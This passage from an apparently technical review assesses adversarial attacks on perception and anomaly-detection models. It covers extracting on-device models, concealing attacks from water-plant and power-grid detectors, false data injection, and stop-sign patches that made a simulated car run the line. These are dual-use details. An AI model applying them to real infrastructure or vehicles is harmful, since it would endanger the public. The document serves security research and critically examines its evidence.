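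Observing how a product behaves does not explain why, however. Two lighter drones behaved differently from the Mini 4 Pro, and Xie and colleagues could only suspect that the lighter drones lacked a check on the tracker's state that DJI's developer documentation describes for more advanced models. An attacker may not need an explanation. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs produced in black-box mode consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system.

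By querying a model, an attacker can learn which categories it recognises and what family of models it belongs to and, with enough answers, can build a working copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, mainly for cloud services, where customers send inputs through a software interface and receive the model's outputs. Extraction there becomes more efficient as it proceeds, because earlier answers help the attacker choose more informative queries.

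The survey also states that black-box access is enough to reconstruct core components of autonomous driving, such as models for object detection and path planning. This claim is only about components, so the obstacles to querying a finished car through its camera still apply.

The survey's example of real harm is even weaker. Zhao and colleagues cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates to show what attackers can do with extracted models and biometric data. MITRE lists what appears to be the same case, but classifies it as phishing with a voice deepfake. Imitating a person's voice requires recordings of that person, but not an extracted model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet quantify theoretically how much of a model an attacker could extract under different constraints.

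### Reading a model stored on a device

Many products run their models on the device, which avoids delays and keeps the user's data private but also gives every owner a copy of the model.

Ordinary software reaches a device as processor instructions, but a model usually arrives as a file that describes its layers and lists its parameters. A separate program, the inference engine, does the calculations. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) of Skyld AI explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* that most makers rely on a few engines, many of them open source. The file formats are well known as a result, so a model file is fairly easy to recognise.

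SafetyCore is a Google service that checks images on Android phones for nudity so that the Messages app can blur them. Researchers studied it on a Google Pixel 6 running Android 15. The model was in the phone's storage in readable form, and the researchers recovered its entire architecture and all its parameters.

The parameters had been converted from the 32-bit numbers normally used in training to 8-bit integers, which take up less space. This conversion, called quantization, loses some precision. In a simple version with a scale factor of 0.02, a parameter of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, and multiplying 7 by 0.02 gives 0.14. The phone also uses these rounded values, so someone copying its behaviour loses very little by not having the originals. Guyomard and colleagues observed no significant differences between the deployed model and their reconstruction, and the copy was good enough for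 them to defeat the filter.

In Biggio and Roli's terms, the researchers had obtained the features and the parameters but not the training data. Even the complete file did not include Google's training objective, so the researchers inferred it from the network's structure and its outputs for trial images.

Encryption would have hidden the stored file, but Guyomard and colleagues argue that someone with sufficient control of the device could still capture the model, because the device must decrypt it before running it. They did not need to do this with SafetyCore, so their experiment does not show how difficult it would be on a well-protected product.

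The SafetyCore experiment is strong evidence of a weakness in one phone service. Cars and drones that store their models in the same formats may have the same weakness, but the experiment did not test whether their owners could reach the model files. A model file also contains only part of the system. Even with a perfect copy of a sign classifier, an attacker might learn nothing about how the car remembers signs, which can determine whether a perception error has any effect.

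### Measuring power, emissions and timing

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the operations it performs and the numbers it handles. The time a calculation takes can vary too. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels. In principle, they can reveal something about a model even if its file is encrypted and its answers are hidden.

Measuring a chip's power use or emissions generally requires being very close to it while it runs the model, which in practice often means owning the device and opening it. Timing attacks on a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, usually require the attacker to run their own software on the same machine. A person at the roadside can do neither to a passing car, although the owner of an identical car might be able to.

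Zhao and colleagues report that side channels expose models in edge computing, where computation happens on or near the device, and in federated learning, where many devices train a model together. They mention electromagnetic measurements and cache timing. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) list side-channel attacks separately from model extraction among eight ways of attacking a vehicle's vision system.

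Both are surveys, and their lists show that specialists take the threat seriously. They are much weaker evidence than the SafetyCore experiment, for which the phone, the software and the extent of the copy are known. How much a side channel reveals depends on the chip, the model and the quality of the measurements. A result from one small processor cannot be assumed to hold for a car's computer, which may be running other tasks at the same time. "Model extraction" can also mean recovering only the number of layers or recovering every weight, which would be a far greater achievement. The surveys' general statements therefore do not justify treating side channels as a proven way to copy a vehicle's entire model.

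### Whether a buyer can reverse-engineer a car or drone

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can learn about a model by buying a product that uses it. Wang and colleagues state that commercial sign recognition is closed to the public and that nobody has an effective general method for reverse-engineering it. A year later, Xie and colleagues assumed that an attacker could buy the same drone as the target, reverse-engineer it and gain full knowledge of its tracking model. Four researchers worked on both papers.

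Wang and colleagues cite no source for their statement. It is hard to cite evidence that a method does not exist, and they had worked on these systems enough for their view to carry some weight. But it is still an expert judgement from 2024, and they do not report trying to extract a model from any of the cars.

Xie and colleagues cite three works, one on reverse-engineering systems such as drones and two on recovering machine-learning models. One of the two on model recovery concerns models compiled for x86 processors, the family found in most PCs. This research is relevant but does not show that the method works on a particular drone's chip and software. Their own experiments do not show this either, because they had full knowledge of the open-source trackers for which they designed their patterns and tested the commercial drones only as black boxes. They left a better understanding of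 the commercial systems to future work.

Each team chose an assumption about the attacker that suited its experiments. Wang and colleagues used theirs to explain why they relied on transfer. Xie and colleagues used theirs to justify a white-box design. They also argued that the design's weak transfer should not be a major concern, partly because reverse engineering had advanced, but they did not do any reverse engineering in the study.

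The two positions can both be true, because a determined buyer may be able to take apart one particular product even if no method works on commercial products in general. For example, three researchers recovered the entire SafetyCore model from an ordinary phone. This does not show that the same is possible with a DJI drone or a car's camera unit.

On this evidence, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on secrecy, because one buyer who reverse-engineers the model could expose every unit that runs it. White-box results describe the danger if reverse engineering succeeds, so they don't measure what attackers can do to cars today. Neither paper gives the probability or cost of success, so tests on commercial products remain the better guide to present risk.

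### Why recording matters more in a plant

Testing an altered sign on a sign classifier produces a label and need not alert anyone, but testing an input on a plant's anomaly detector can set off an alarm, since that is one of the detector's only two outputs.

In the version that ud din and colleagues describe for vehicles, the detector compares each new set of measurements with a prediction from earlier ones. A false reading sent as a query departs from that prediction. The most informative queries lie close to the alarm threshold, and an attacker trying to find the threshold must sometimes set off the alarm.

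An attacker could try to locate the threshold for one sensor by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. Seven queries would narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width, and about half of them would set off the alarm. Repeating this for 50 sensors would take 350 false readings and set off about 175 alarms. The attacker may not even see the results, because alarms appear on the operators' screens and not on the sensor channel.

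A few queries might still pass unnoticed. If a detector scores one reading per second and 0.1% of normal readings exceed its threshold, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, and its operators may have stopped paying attention to them. A poorly tuned detector could therefore let an attacker send more queries without being noticed. This inference is based on how detectors are designed rather than on measurements.

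Passive recording changes no readings, so the detector has nothing unusual to score. A long recording of normal operation may also closely resemble the detector's training set. An attacker can use it to build a surrogate detector and experiment on that offline, as in the water-plant experiments described in a later section.

The work of ud din and colleagues suggests what an attacker might achieve with recordings. They assume that the attacker can record long periods of normal traffic on a vehicle's network unnoticed, interpret it using public specifications, and overwrite messages because the network does not check who sent them. The attacker does not know the detector's settings or the equations that describe the vehicle. In simulation, the resulting false readings moved an electric car 2.51 metres out of its lane while evading five intrusion detection systems. In a test that connected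 real-time hardware to a simulated truck, false readings changed the truck's speed by about 8 km/h.

These results show that recordings can replace inside knowledge if the assumptions hold. The experiments did not test whether anyone would notice the recording, and a water plant differs from a vehicle in equipment and pace. Like evasion in a plant, recording first requires an intrusion.

A recording can also go out of date. A replaced pump or a change in demand can alter the system's normal behavior. A surrogate trained on the old data may then classify false readings as normal, even though the plant's own detector would flag them if engineers have retrained it.

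## Experiments on recorded data from plants, power grids and medical devices

An attacker with a long recording of a plant can test false readings offline, and researchers who test anomaly detectors do much the same. They train a detector on a recording of normal operation and run it on a second recording, made during an attack on the equipment. Then they alter the second recording's readings and count how many alarms disappear. The pumps and tanks behave identically in every run, so any change in the alarms comes from the altered readings.

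This work relies mainly on two recordings. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, collected both from small working plants in Singapore, according to *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 deliberate attacks, some meant to overfill a tank and others to burst a pipe or stop filtration. Its 51 variables come from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves. WADI (Water Distribution) covers a network of reservoirs and consumer tanks over 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks.

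### What concealment means for a detector

A reconstruction-based detector raises an alarm when its error in rebuilding the current readings exceeds a threshold. It is trained only on normal operation, because examples of attacks are hard to collect without damaging the plant. A related design predicts the next readings from earlier ones and compares the prediction with the actual readings. In both designs, the error measures how poorly the readings fit the patterns of normal operation, and the detector has no description of attacks.

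To go undetected, an intruder who has already disturbed the water must therefore send false readings that the detector can rebuild accurately. Erba and colleagues call this a concealment attack. The false readings must be consistent with each other and with every reading the intruder cannot change, but they need not be close to the true ones.

An invented example with two sensors shows why a false reading needs to be consistent with the other sensor's reading. During an attack, the readings differ from the values rebuilt by the network by 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.05 against an alarm threshold of 0.02. The intruder controls only the first sensor and replaces its reading with an old, normal one. This reduces the first difference to 0.1, but it also changes the network's rebuilt value for the second sensor, and that difference grows to 0.4. The error rises to 0.085,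 even further above the threshold. A better choice for the first reading might leave both differences at 0.1, for an error of 0.01 and no alarm.

### Two water networks, with and without inside knowledge

Erba and colleagues tested this on WADI and on BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network. BATADAL has 43 variables, a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The researchers simulated those attacks again because the original data already contained hand-made concealment. From WADI they used 82 sensors and 15 attacks. Before any concealment, the detector's recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, meaning it missed 40% and 32% of the time steps under attack. It raised false alarms in about 1% of normal time steps.

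The white-box attacker can check candidate readings against the detector and its threshold before sending them. The black-box attacker, who makes no queries, trains a separate network on recorded normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. For comparison, the researchers tested replay, in which the attacker resends readings from an earlier normal day.

| Readings the attacker can change | Recall after replay | Recall after white-box attack | Recall after black-box attack |
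|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, best 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, best 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one controller's sensors | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the paper's best-known result, a white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing the readings of 4 of WADI's 82 sensors. Those four were a best case for the attacker, because for each attack the researchers picked the sensors that an unrestricted attacker had changed most often. A real intruder can change only the sensors served by the equipment they have compromised. The rows for one controller are more realistic in that respect, and white-box recall on WADI is just as low there. But WADI's three controllers split 103 sensors between them, so each handles far more than four on average.

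A detector with a recall of 0.12 would also still raise some alarms. About 6% of WADI's two attack days, or some 10,000 seconds, fall within attacks, and the detector would raise the alarm for about 1,200 of those seconds, an average of 80 per attack. The average does not show how many of the 15 attacks would have raised no alarm at all, which is what matters to an intruder.

Replay needs no computation and no knowledge of the detector, yet it worked almost perfectly when the attacker could replace every reading. With fewer readings, it often made the attack easier to detect, for the reason in the two-sensor example. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 variables raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, but that figure is a rough guide, and which readings the attacker controls can matter more than how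 many. On WADI, replaying 30 sensors raised recall from 0.68 to 0.89, but replaying 70 (85%) lowered it to 0.55, and replaying ten or fewer also lowered it. On BATADAL, replaying every reading from a single controller cut recall to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors mostly depend on one another.

On WADI, the black-box attacker did worse than the white-box attacker but did not need much data. With a tenth of the normal recording, the attacker reduced the detector's recall to 0.24, lower than the 0.31 reached with the full recording. The paper gives both 0.24 and 0.50 for a twentieth of the recording, about 16 hours, so it is unclear how well the attack works with that little data. An attacker who could read and change only one controller's sensors still reduced recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

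The black-box method does not depend on a particular detector, so the researchers also tested its output on two others trained on BATADAL. When the attacker controlled all readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence, and from 0.67 to 0.18 on a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled four readings, recall fell only to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. All three detectors were trained on the same normal data, which makes an attack designed against one more likely to work on the others.

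The black-box method was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per time step. On WADI, the white-box method took 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. New readings arrive from the plant every second, so on an ordinary laptop like the one in the experiment, the white-box method would sometimes have been too slow to finish before the next reading.

Erba and colleagues then moved to the physical WADI plant. They trained the detector on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors reporting every ten seconds, and repeated five manipulations of the equipment that lasted between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment but none when the attacker concealed them, whichever method the attacker used. This shows that a computer can produce convincing false readings as fast as a real plant needs them, but not that an intruder could deliver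 them, because the researchers simulated the change to the readings and gave the attacker access to every sensor. The detector was also somewhat unreliable, raising two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours without any manipulation, or roughly seven a day.

### Hiding an attack from start to finish

Lowering a detector's recall may still leave an intruder exposed. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets a stricter goal, counting an attack as hidden only if the detector never raises an alarm. The detector, trained on SWaT, predicts the next readings from past ones and adds up the errors over ten time steps.

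Each false reading enters the detector's history and changes its next prediction, which the next false reading must then match. This makes the attack harder to conceal, and an attacker who minimises only the current prediction error may be unable to hide a later stage. The researchers therefore assumed a white-box attacker who could also foresee how the plant would evolve, apart from random sensor noise.

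In one version, the detector monitored 12 sensors with continuous values, such as flows and levels. It caught 24 of 34 attacks, with two back-to-back pairs each counted as one attack. The attacker hid 23 of those 24 by changing 2.87 sensors on average. In the other version, the detector also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 components. It caught 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 by changing 3.74 components on average. All three failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not foresee. In one case, four sensors had set off the alarm, and changing a single level reading stopped all four from triggering it.

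Replay was again a poor substitute. It had to change 10.26 of the 26 components on average and failed to hide six attacks. When it could change only continuous readings, it hid just two attacks, because old flow readings did not match the current state of the pumps.

The false readings also often failed against a retrained detector. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks stayed hidden in the simpler version, but only 15 of the 27 did in the version with pumps and valves. Even an attacker whose surrogate matched the detector's design and training data would have set off alarms in the other 12 cases. Erba's black-box method transferred better, but the results are not directly comparable because Erba's measure was a reduction in recall, while Zizzo's counted only attacks that set off no alarms.

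Both studies found that altering the readings from a few well-chosen sensors can be enough for an attack to succeed. But both results depend on the attacker knowing the detector exactly, and in Zizzo's study the attacker also knows in advance how the plant will behave.

### False data that obeys the laws of the grid

Power grids had a mathematical version of this problem before neural networks arrived. Operators cannot measure a grid's whole state directly, so software estimates it from meter readings. The state consists of quantities such as the voltage angle at each bus, a junction where lines meet. In the simplified DC model, the readings z depend on the state x through z = Hx + e, where e is measurement noise and the matrix H describes how the lines connect and conduct. The software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and treats a large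 residual as a sign of bad data.

At a junction where 5 amperes flow in and 3 and 2 flow out, changing only the 5 to a 6 makes the readings inconsistent and increases the residual. If the attacker also changes the 3 to a 4, the readings add up again. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this works for a whole grid. In this attack, called false data injection, the attacker chooses an error c to add to the estimated state x̂ and adds Hc to the readings z, where H is the matrix that relates the state to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂. This is the same residual as without the attack, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases. However, the attacker needs accurate knowledge of H and control over every meter whose reading has to change.

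Researchers then trained classifiers to recognise false data that the residual check misses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed early on, in *ConAML*, that an attacker might defeat both the check and the classifier by making a second change that also obeys the grid's equations. Such a change alters the classifier's input but not the residual. They simulated a grid with 39 buses and 46 flow readings. Their black-box attacker had a surrogate trained on similar data and could see only the compromised meters. The defender's classifier, 98.3% accurate overall, caught 14.4% of the false data when the attacker controlled 10 readings, 4.3% with 13 and 28.1% with 15. Controlling more meters did not reliably help the attacker, because each may add another equation to satisfy.

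Li and colleagues also tried the method of Erba and colleagues on the same grid. All of its output got past the classifier, but over 90% violated the grid's equations, so the ordinary residual check would have rejected that portion. A network that has learned roughly how readings relate can get its output past another such network, but that output won't reliably satisfy an exact equation. This supports keeping the residual check alongside the classifier.

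Their experiment on SWaT is weaker because the "anomalies" to be hidden were random noise that the researchers had added to normal readings, not the attacks recorded in SWaT. Making noise look normal is probably much easier than hiding an overflowing tank. Detection fell from 97.2% to between 1.1% and 2.3% when the attacker controlled two, five or seven flow readings. The attacker respected the limits that the pipes impose, which the researchers confirmed with the plant's managers.

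### The 2026 smart-grid study

In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) used a simulated grid of 14 buses, a standard test case. They trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on 1,200 normal snapshots and 1,200 with false data that passes the residual check. Its macro-F1 was 0.97. Macro-F1 is the average of the two categories' F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall. When an attacker searched for false data that obeyed the grid's equations and that the forest would classify as normal, macro-F1 fell to 0.33.

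That number means the forest had become about as useful as no detector. If half the snapshots are attacks, a detector that labels everything normal has an F1 of 0.67 for normal snapshots and 0 for attacks, so its macro-F1 is 0.33.

In a separate test, the grid had some unmetered lines and the attacker had to maintain a meaningful false shift in the state. The detector's macro-F1 had been 0.89, but its recall fell to 0.26 in this test. Adversarial training, covered in a later section, recovered part of the loss. In both tests, the attacker's search relied on the forest's estimate of how suspicious each candidate looked. Outside a simulation, the attacker would need either a copy of the detector or a great many unnoticed queries to get these estimates.

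The study also measured how the attacker's knowledge of the grid affects detection. In another test on the simulated grid, a detector that used the residuals caught 99% of false values from an attacker who did not know the grid's layout, at a false-alarm rate of about 6%. An attacker with complete knowledge set off alarms no more often than ordinary operation did. Attacks made with partial knowledge were the easiest of all to detect, because they involved large changes that were not quite consistent with one another.

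Grid operators use a more accurate, nonlinear model called AC, and false data designed for the DC model does not generally pass its checks. In the simulations, the AC check stopped flagging such data only as the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50% to 100%. An attacker who knew the AC model exactly could shift one estimated angle by 4 degrees on both the 14-bus grid and a 118-bus grid without setting off either of the two standard tests. A test that tracked the estimate over time caught every abrupt shift on the smaller grid but only 10% of the slowest ones.

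Attackers can sometimes evade a detector without adversarial perturbation. Hoque and colleagues also analysed recorded traffic from substations, using a detector trained only on message headers, which give each message's type and destination. It caught 98% of the time windows in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11% of those in which the attacker changed a reported value. The value is in the body of the message, so no model trained only on headers could have found the change. A detector's poor result may be due more to missing information than to weakness in what it learned.

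### Message timing and learned adversaries

Two other studies from 2026 examined attacks that don't rely on false sensor values. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) studied detectors that classify industrial network traffic by summarising all the messages in each time window. The attacker changes only the timing of its own messages, and doesn't query the detector or build a surrogate model. The researchers tested three types of classifier on two public datasets of industrial traffic.

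The share of attack windows that escaped detection varied widely with the type of traffic. Almost none escaped for several categories in one collection, while 96% escaped a neural network for one category in the other. Part of that success is an artefact of counting, since moving messages can empty a window, leaving no record for the detector to classify. Larger changes in timing worked better but were easier to notice. A monitor for clock drift missed 92% of the altered traffic at the smallest setting and 34% at the largest. An attacker who instead searched by querying the detector needed from 10 to about 330,000 queries, depending on the category.

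In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built an adversary that learns by trial and error to disturb a process without being noticed. They trained it in simulation, then tested it on a physical liquid-mixing rig with controllers and network equipment of the kind factories use. Against five neural-network detectors, it reduced recall by 17% to 28% in the black-box setting, 29% to 69% in the grey-box and up to 99.95% in the white-box. A cautious version made the process miss its targets by 3%, while an aggressive version tripled that error but was easier to detect.

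This is stronger evidence of a system-level effect than any altered recording, because the process on the rig actually went wrong. However, Pasikhani and colleagues did not include detectors based on physical rules, which might have detected a mixture that kept missing its target. The large gap between black-box and white-box results also suggests that hiding a detector's details has some value, at least until someone obtains them.

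### Heart rhythms, implants and brain interfaces

Researchers have tested medical signals this way much less than water data. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, Xintian Han and colleagues made small, smooth changes to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The changes caused a deep network to misclassify the heart rhythm, although specialists could not see them. Smoothness matters because the perturbations ordinarily used on images make a heart trace jagged in a way that no heart produces.

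The changes were made to stored recordings. To do this to a patient, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the electrode and the classifier, or alter the file before anyone analysed it. Implanted defibrillators are harder to study this way because they may respond to a dangerous rhythm with a shock, and a recording cannot show how that shock would change the heartbeats that follow.

Research on attacks against brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into speech, text or commands, is at an earlier stage. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) list the machine-learning models that process neural data among the possible targets of an attack, which is a reason to run experiments but not experimental evidence. They also warn that security research lags well behind the devices, the first of which are now passing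 clinical trials. Most of the work so far has concerned EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

### The limits of a recording

Almost every experiment on plant data assumes that the attacker has already broken in and can change what the detector receives, usually without changing what the controllers receive. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the attacker could not change the two separately, so the same false readings had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack. The attacker found no effective way to do this, even with complete knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behavior. A plant whose detector and controllers demonstrably receive the same signals may therefore be much harder to deceive than these recall figures suggest.

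Another concern is that these studies rely on few datasets. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) calls SWaT and WADI standard benchmarks and adds only one other dataset, HAI, which combines real equipment with a simulated power plant. Nishad and colleagues used SWaT and WADI for their work on physical constraints, as did *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), which added air-quality data. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) criticizes evasion studies for repeatedly adapting the same public attacks and producing only a few hidden ones, each for a specific detector. SWaT covers one small plant over 11 days, so agreement among papers that use it does not show that their results hold elsewhere.

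Even results on the same dataset can be hard to compare. Some researchers use SWaT's readings second by second, while others reduce them to about a tenth as many. WADI has 82, 123 or 127 variables, depending on the paper. Zizzo and colleagues left out several of SWaT's chemical sensors after finding that these sensors had drifted so far between the normal days and the attack days that ordinary readings looked anomalous. A team that kept them would be attacking a different detector, probably one with more false alarms.

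The way researchers split a recording into training and test data can also inflate the detector's score before any attack begins. Neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so if researchers shuffle them before splitting, they test the detector on near-copies of its training examples. On a public set of grid recordings, Hoque and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 0.96 with shuffling. It fell to 0.88 on average when they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and to 0.80 when they tested on the final quarter. An evasion study that uses the shuffled score as its baseline will overstate how much protection the attack removed.

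None of the recordings includes an operator who could respond to the detector. The attacks in SWaT and WADI continue to the end whether or not an alarm sounds, so an alarm in the first minute makes no more difference than one in the last. A real operator might act on the first alarm or ignore it. The detector that Hoque and colleagues ran on substation traffic would produce about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and they warn that staff could tire of them. How long an attack stays hidden depends partly on whether anyone still checks the alarms, and researchers can't measure that by altering a recording.

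## Controlled physical trials on models the researchers could inspect

Researchers can test attacks on camera-based classifiers under more realistic conditions than plant recordings allow, because they can print a pattern, hang it beside a road and film it. In most of the trials in this section, the researchers chose the model, knew its parameters and decided where to place the camera.

### From image files to printed objects

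The first image perturbations were only changes to pixel values in a file. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images on paper and viewed them through a smartphone camera, and a classifier still mislabelled some of them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the debate that followed over whether this mattered for a moving car. Lu and others reported in 2017 that such attacks did not easily work under realistic changes of view. Other teams soon produced attacks that did, including the altered stop signs that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Lu's group replied that these signs did not fool the best object detectors of the time.

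The two sides were partly testing different things, because a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene as well as classify it. Physical attacks on detectors soon followed, and Shen and colleagues note two papers that demonstrated them in 2018.

### Why a pattern must survive distance, angle and light

A sign's size in a camera image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If a stop sign 76 cm wide is 76 pixels across at 10 metres, it is only 19 pixels across at 40 metres. A detail 1 cm wide shrinks from one pixel across to a quarter of a pixel and blends into its surroundings. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, the sign looks half as wide as from the front. Sun, cloud and headlights change its brightness and colour, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Strong daylight can also wash out a projected pattern, which only adds light to a surface.

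An attacker altering an image file needs only a change δ that works for one input x. On a road, each view i produces a different image xᵢ, and the same physical pattern changes each image by a different δᵢ. The pattern succeeds only if the model misclassifies xᵢ + δᵢ for most of the views that matter.

Experimenters judge a candidate pattern by its average effect over many views. Eykholt and colleagues used photographs taken under varied conditions as well as simulated changes, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. They also confined the pattern to the sign, since an attacker cannot change the background, and allowed for printing errors. Because a camera cannot register a change that is too faint, the patterns on the stop signs were plainly visible, though they resembled graffiti.

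### The altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues built both of the classifiers they attacked and had complete knowledge of them. One distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. The other used a German dataset of road signs, into which the researchers had put American stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). Five of these were at 5 feet, at angles of up to 60 degrees, while those beyond 20 feet were all head-on. They wanted the first classifier to classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45". A printed poster covering the sign and one set of stickers on a real sign each succeeded from all 15 positions. A second set of stickers succeeded from only ten, and four of its five failures were at 5 feet.

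The researchers then fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign along a straight track, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and travelling at no more than 20 miles per hour. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. It classified the clean sign correctly each time, but classified the sign as a speed limit in every frame with the poster and in 84.8% of frames with the better set of stickers. Against the second classifier, stickers succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

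The researchers counted a misreading as a success only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. This control rules out blur or distance as the explanation, so the pattern clearly caused the error for these two models.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign sat where the classifier expected it. When they cropped at random, the share of images given the intended wrong label averaged 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although 90% and 100%, respectively, still received some wrong label. They did not control the light and took the frames from very few drives, so the 84.8% figure is less precise than it looks. They left open whether the method would work on a model whose parameters the attacker did not know. A person drove the car, so the classifier's output did not control the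 brakes.

### Why high success rates did not make the car run the stop line

Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to classify every few frames and take a majority vote. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would usually win such a vote. Many driving systems instead use a tracker, which starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a longer run of misses. Settings used by the driving system Baidu Apollo require four detections to start tracking and six misses to stop. If a detector misses a sign in 60% of frames, independently each time, the probability that it misses all of a given six consecutive frames is about 5%. With another published setting, which requires 40 misses, the probability is about one in a billion.

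The timing of the misreadings also matters. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 miles per hour, with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres. A misreading closer to the sign than that comes too late to affect whether the car can stop in time. All 15 stationary positions in the stop-sign experiment were within 12 metres of the sign.

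These two facts mostly explain why, as Wang and colleagues reported in 2023, none of the earlier stop-sign attacks made their simulated car cross the line. One of those attacks was a later version of Eykholt's method, adapted to the detector YOLO v2. The table shows how often that detector found the sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Earlier attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
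| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0% |

The table shows that this earlier attack's average success rate of 71.2% is weak evidence that it worked. The average covers nine distance bands. In the five beyond 20 metres, the detector missed even the clean sign, and each miss counted as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Eykholt's control, which leaves out positions where the model fails even without the attack, would have removed most of the apparent success.

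Wang and colleagues traced the failure to how researchers had designed earlier patterns, which gave equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. The sign doubles in apparent size as a car goes from 40 metres away to 20, and again from 20 to 10, but at a steady speed the first stretch takes twice as long. The sign therefore looks small in far more frames than it looks large. The earlier designs also gave weight to distances at which the car can no longer stop. The new design concentrated on the stretch between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where braking must begin.

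With the new patterns, the simulated car crossed the line in 100% of runs with YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour. With YOLO v3, it did so in 40% of runs at 25 miles per hour and 100% at 30. With YOLO v5, it did so in 10% of runs at 25 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35, though the 10% rate required a further adjustment. The paper's reported increase of around 70% is the average of these six rates, measured from a baseline of zero. The researchers left out three other combinations of speed and detector because the car crossed the line even when the sign was clean.

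The original finding of zero violations applied only to stop signs and the default settings. When the researchers made the car brake more gently at 35 miles per hour, an earlier attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. At that speed, the car needs about 36 metres to stop with gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, compared with 20 metres with hard braking, so it has to recognise the sign from further away, where the pattern works better. In a separate test, an earlier pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to simulated collisions in from none to all of the runs, depending on the speed and the detector.

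Each rate comes from only ten runs. If the true violation rate were 10%, ten runs would show no violations about 35% of the time. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance band, whereas a real detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical frame. Long runs of misses may therefore be more common on a road than in the simulation, which would make the earlier attacks somewhat more dangerous than the zero rates suggest.

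### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that few studies tested how an attack or defence affected the vehicle's behaviour. They surveyed 53 papers published up to 2021, and only 16 of their 63 entries for attacks and defences (25.4%) included such a test. The share was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied part of the car. By contrast, every attack paper in a comparable survey of drones tested the whole system, as did 94% in a survey of speech recognition. Cost is one likely reason for the lack of vehicle tests, since a suitable car can cost $250,000. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed a white-box attacker, who can inspect the model.

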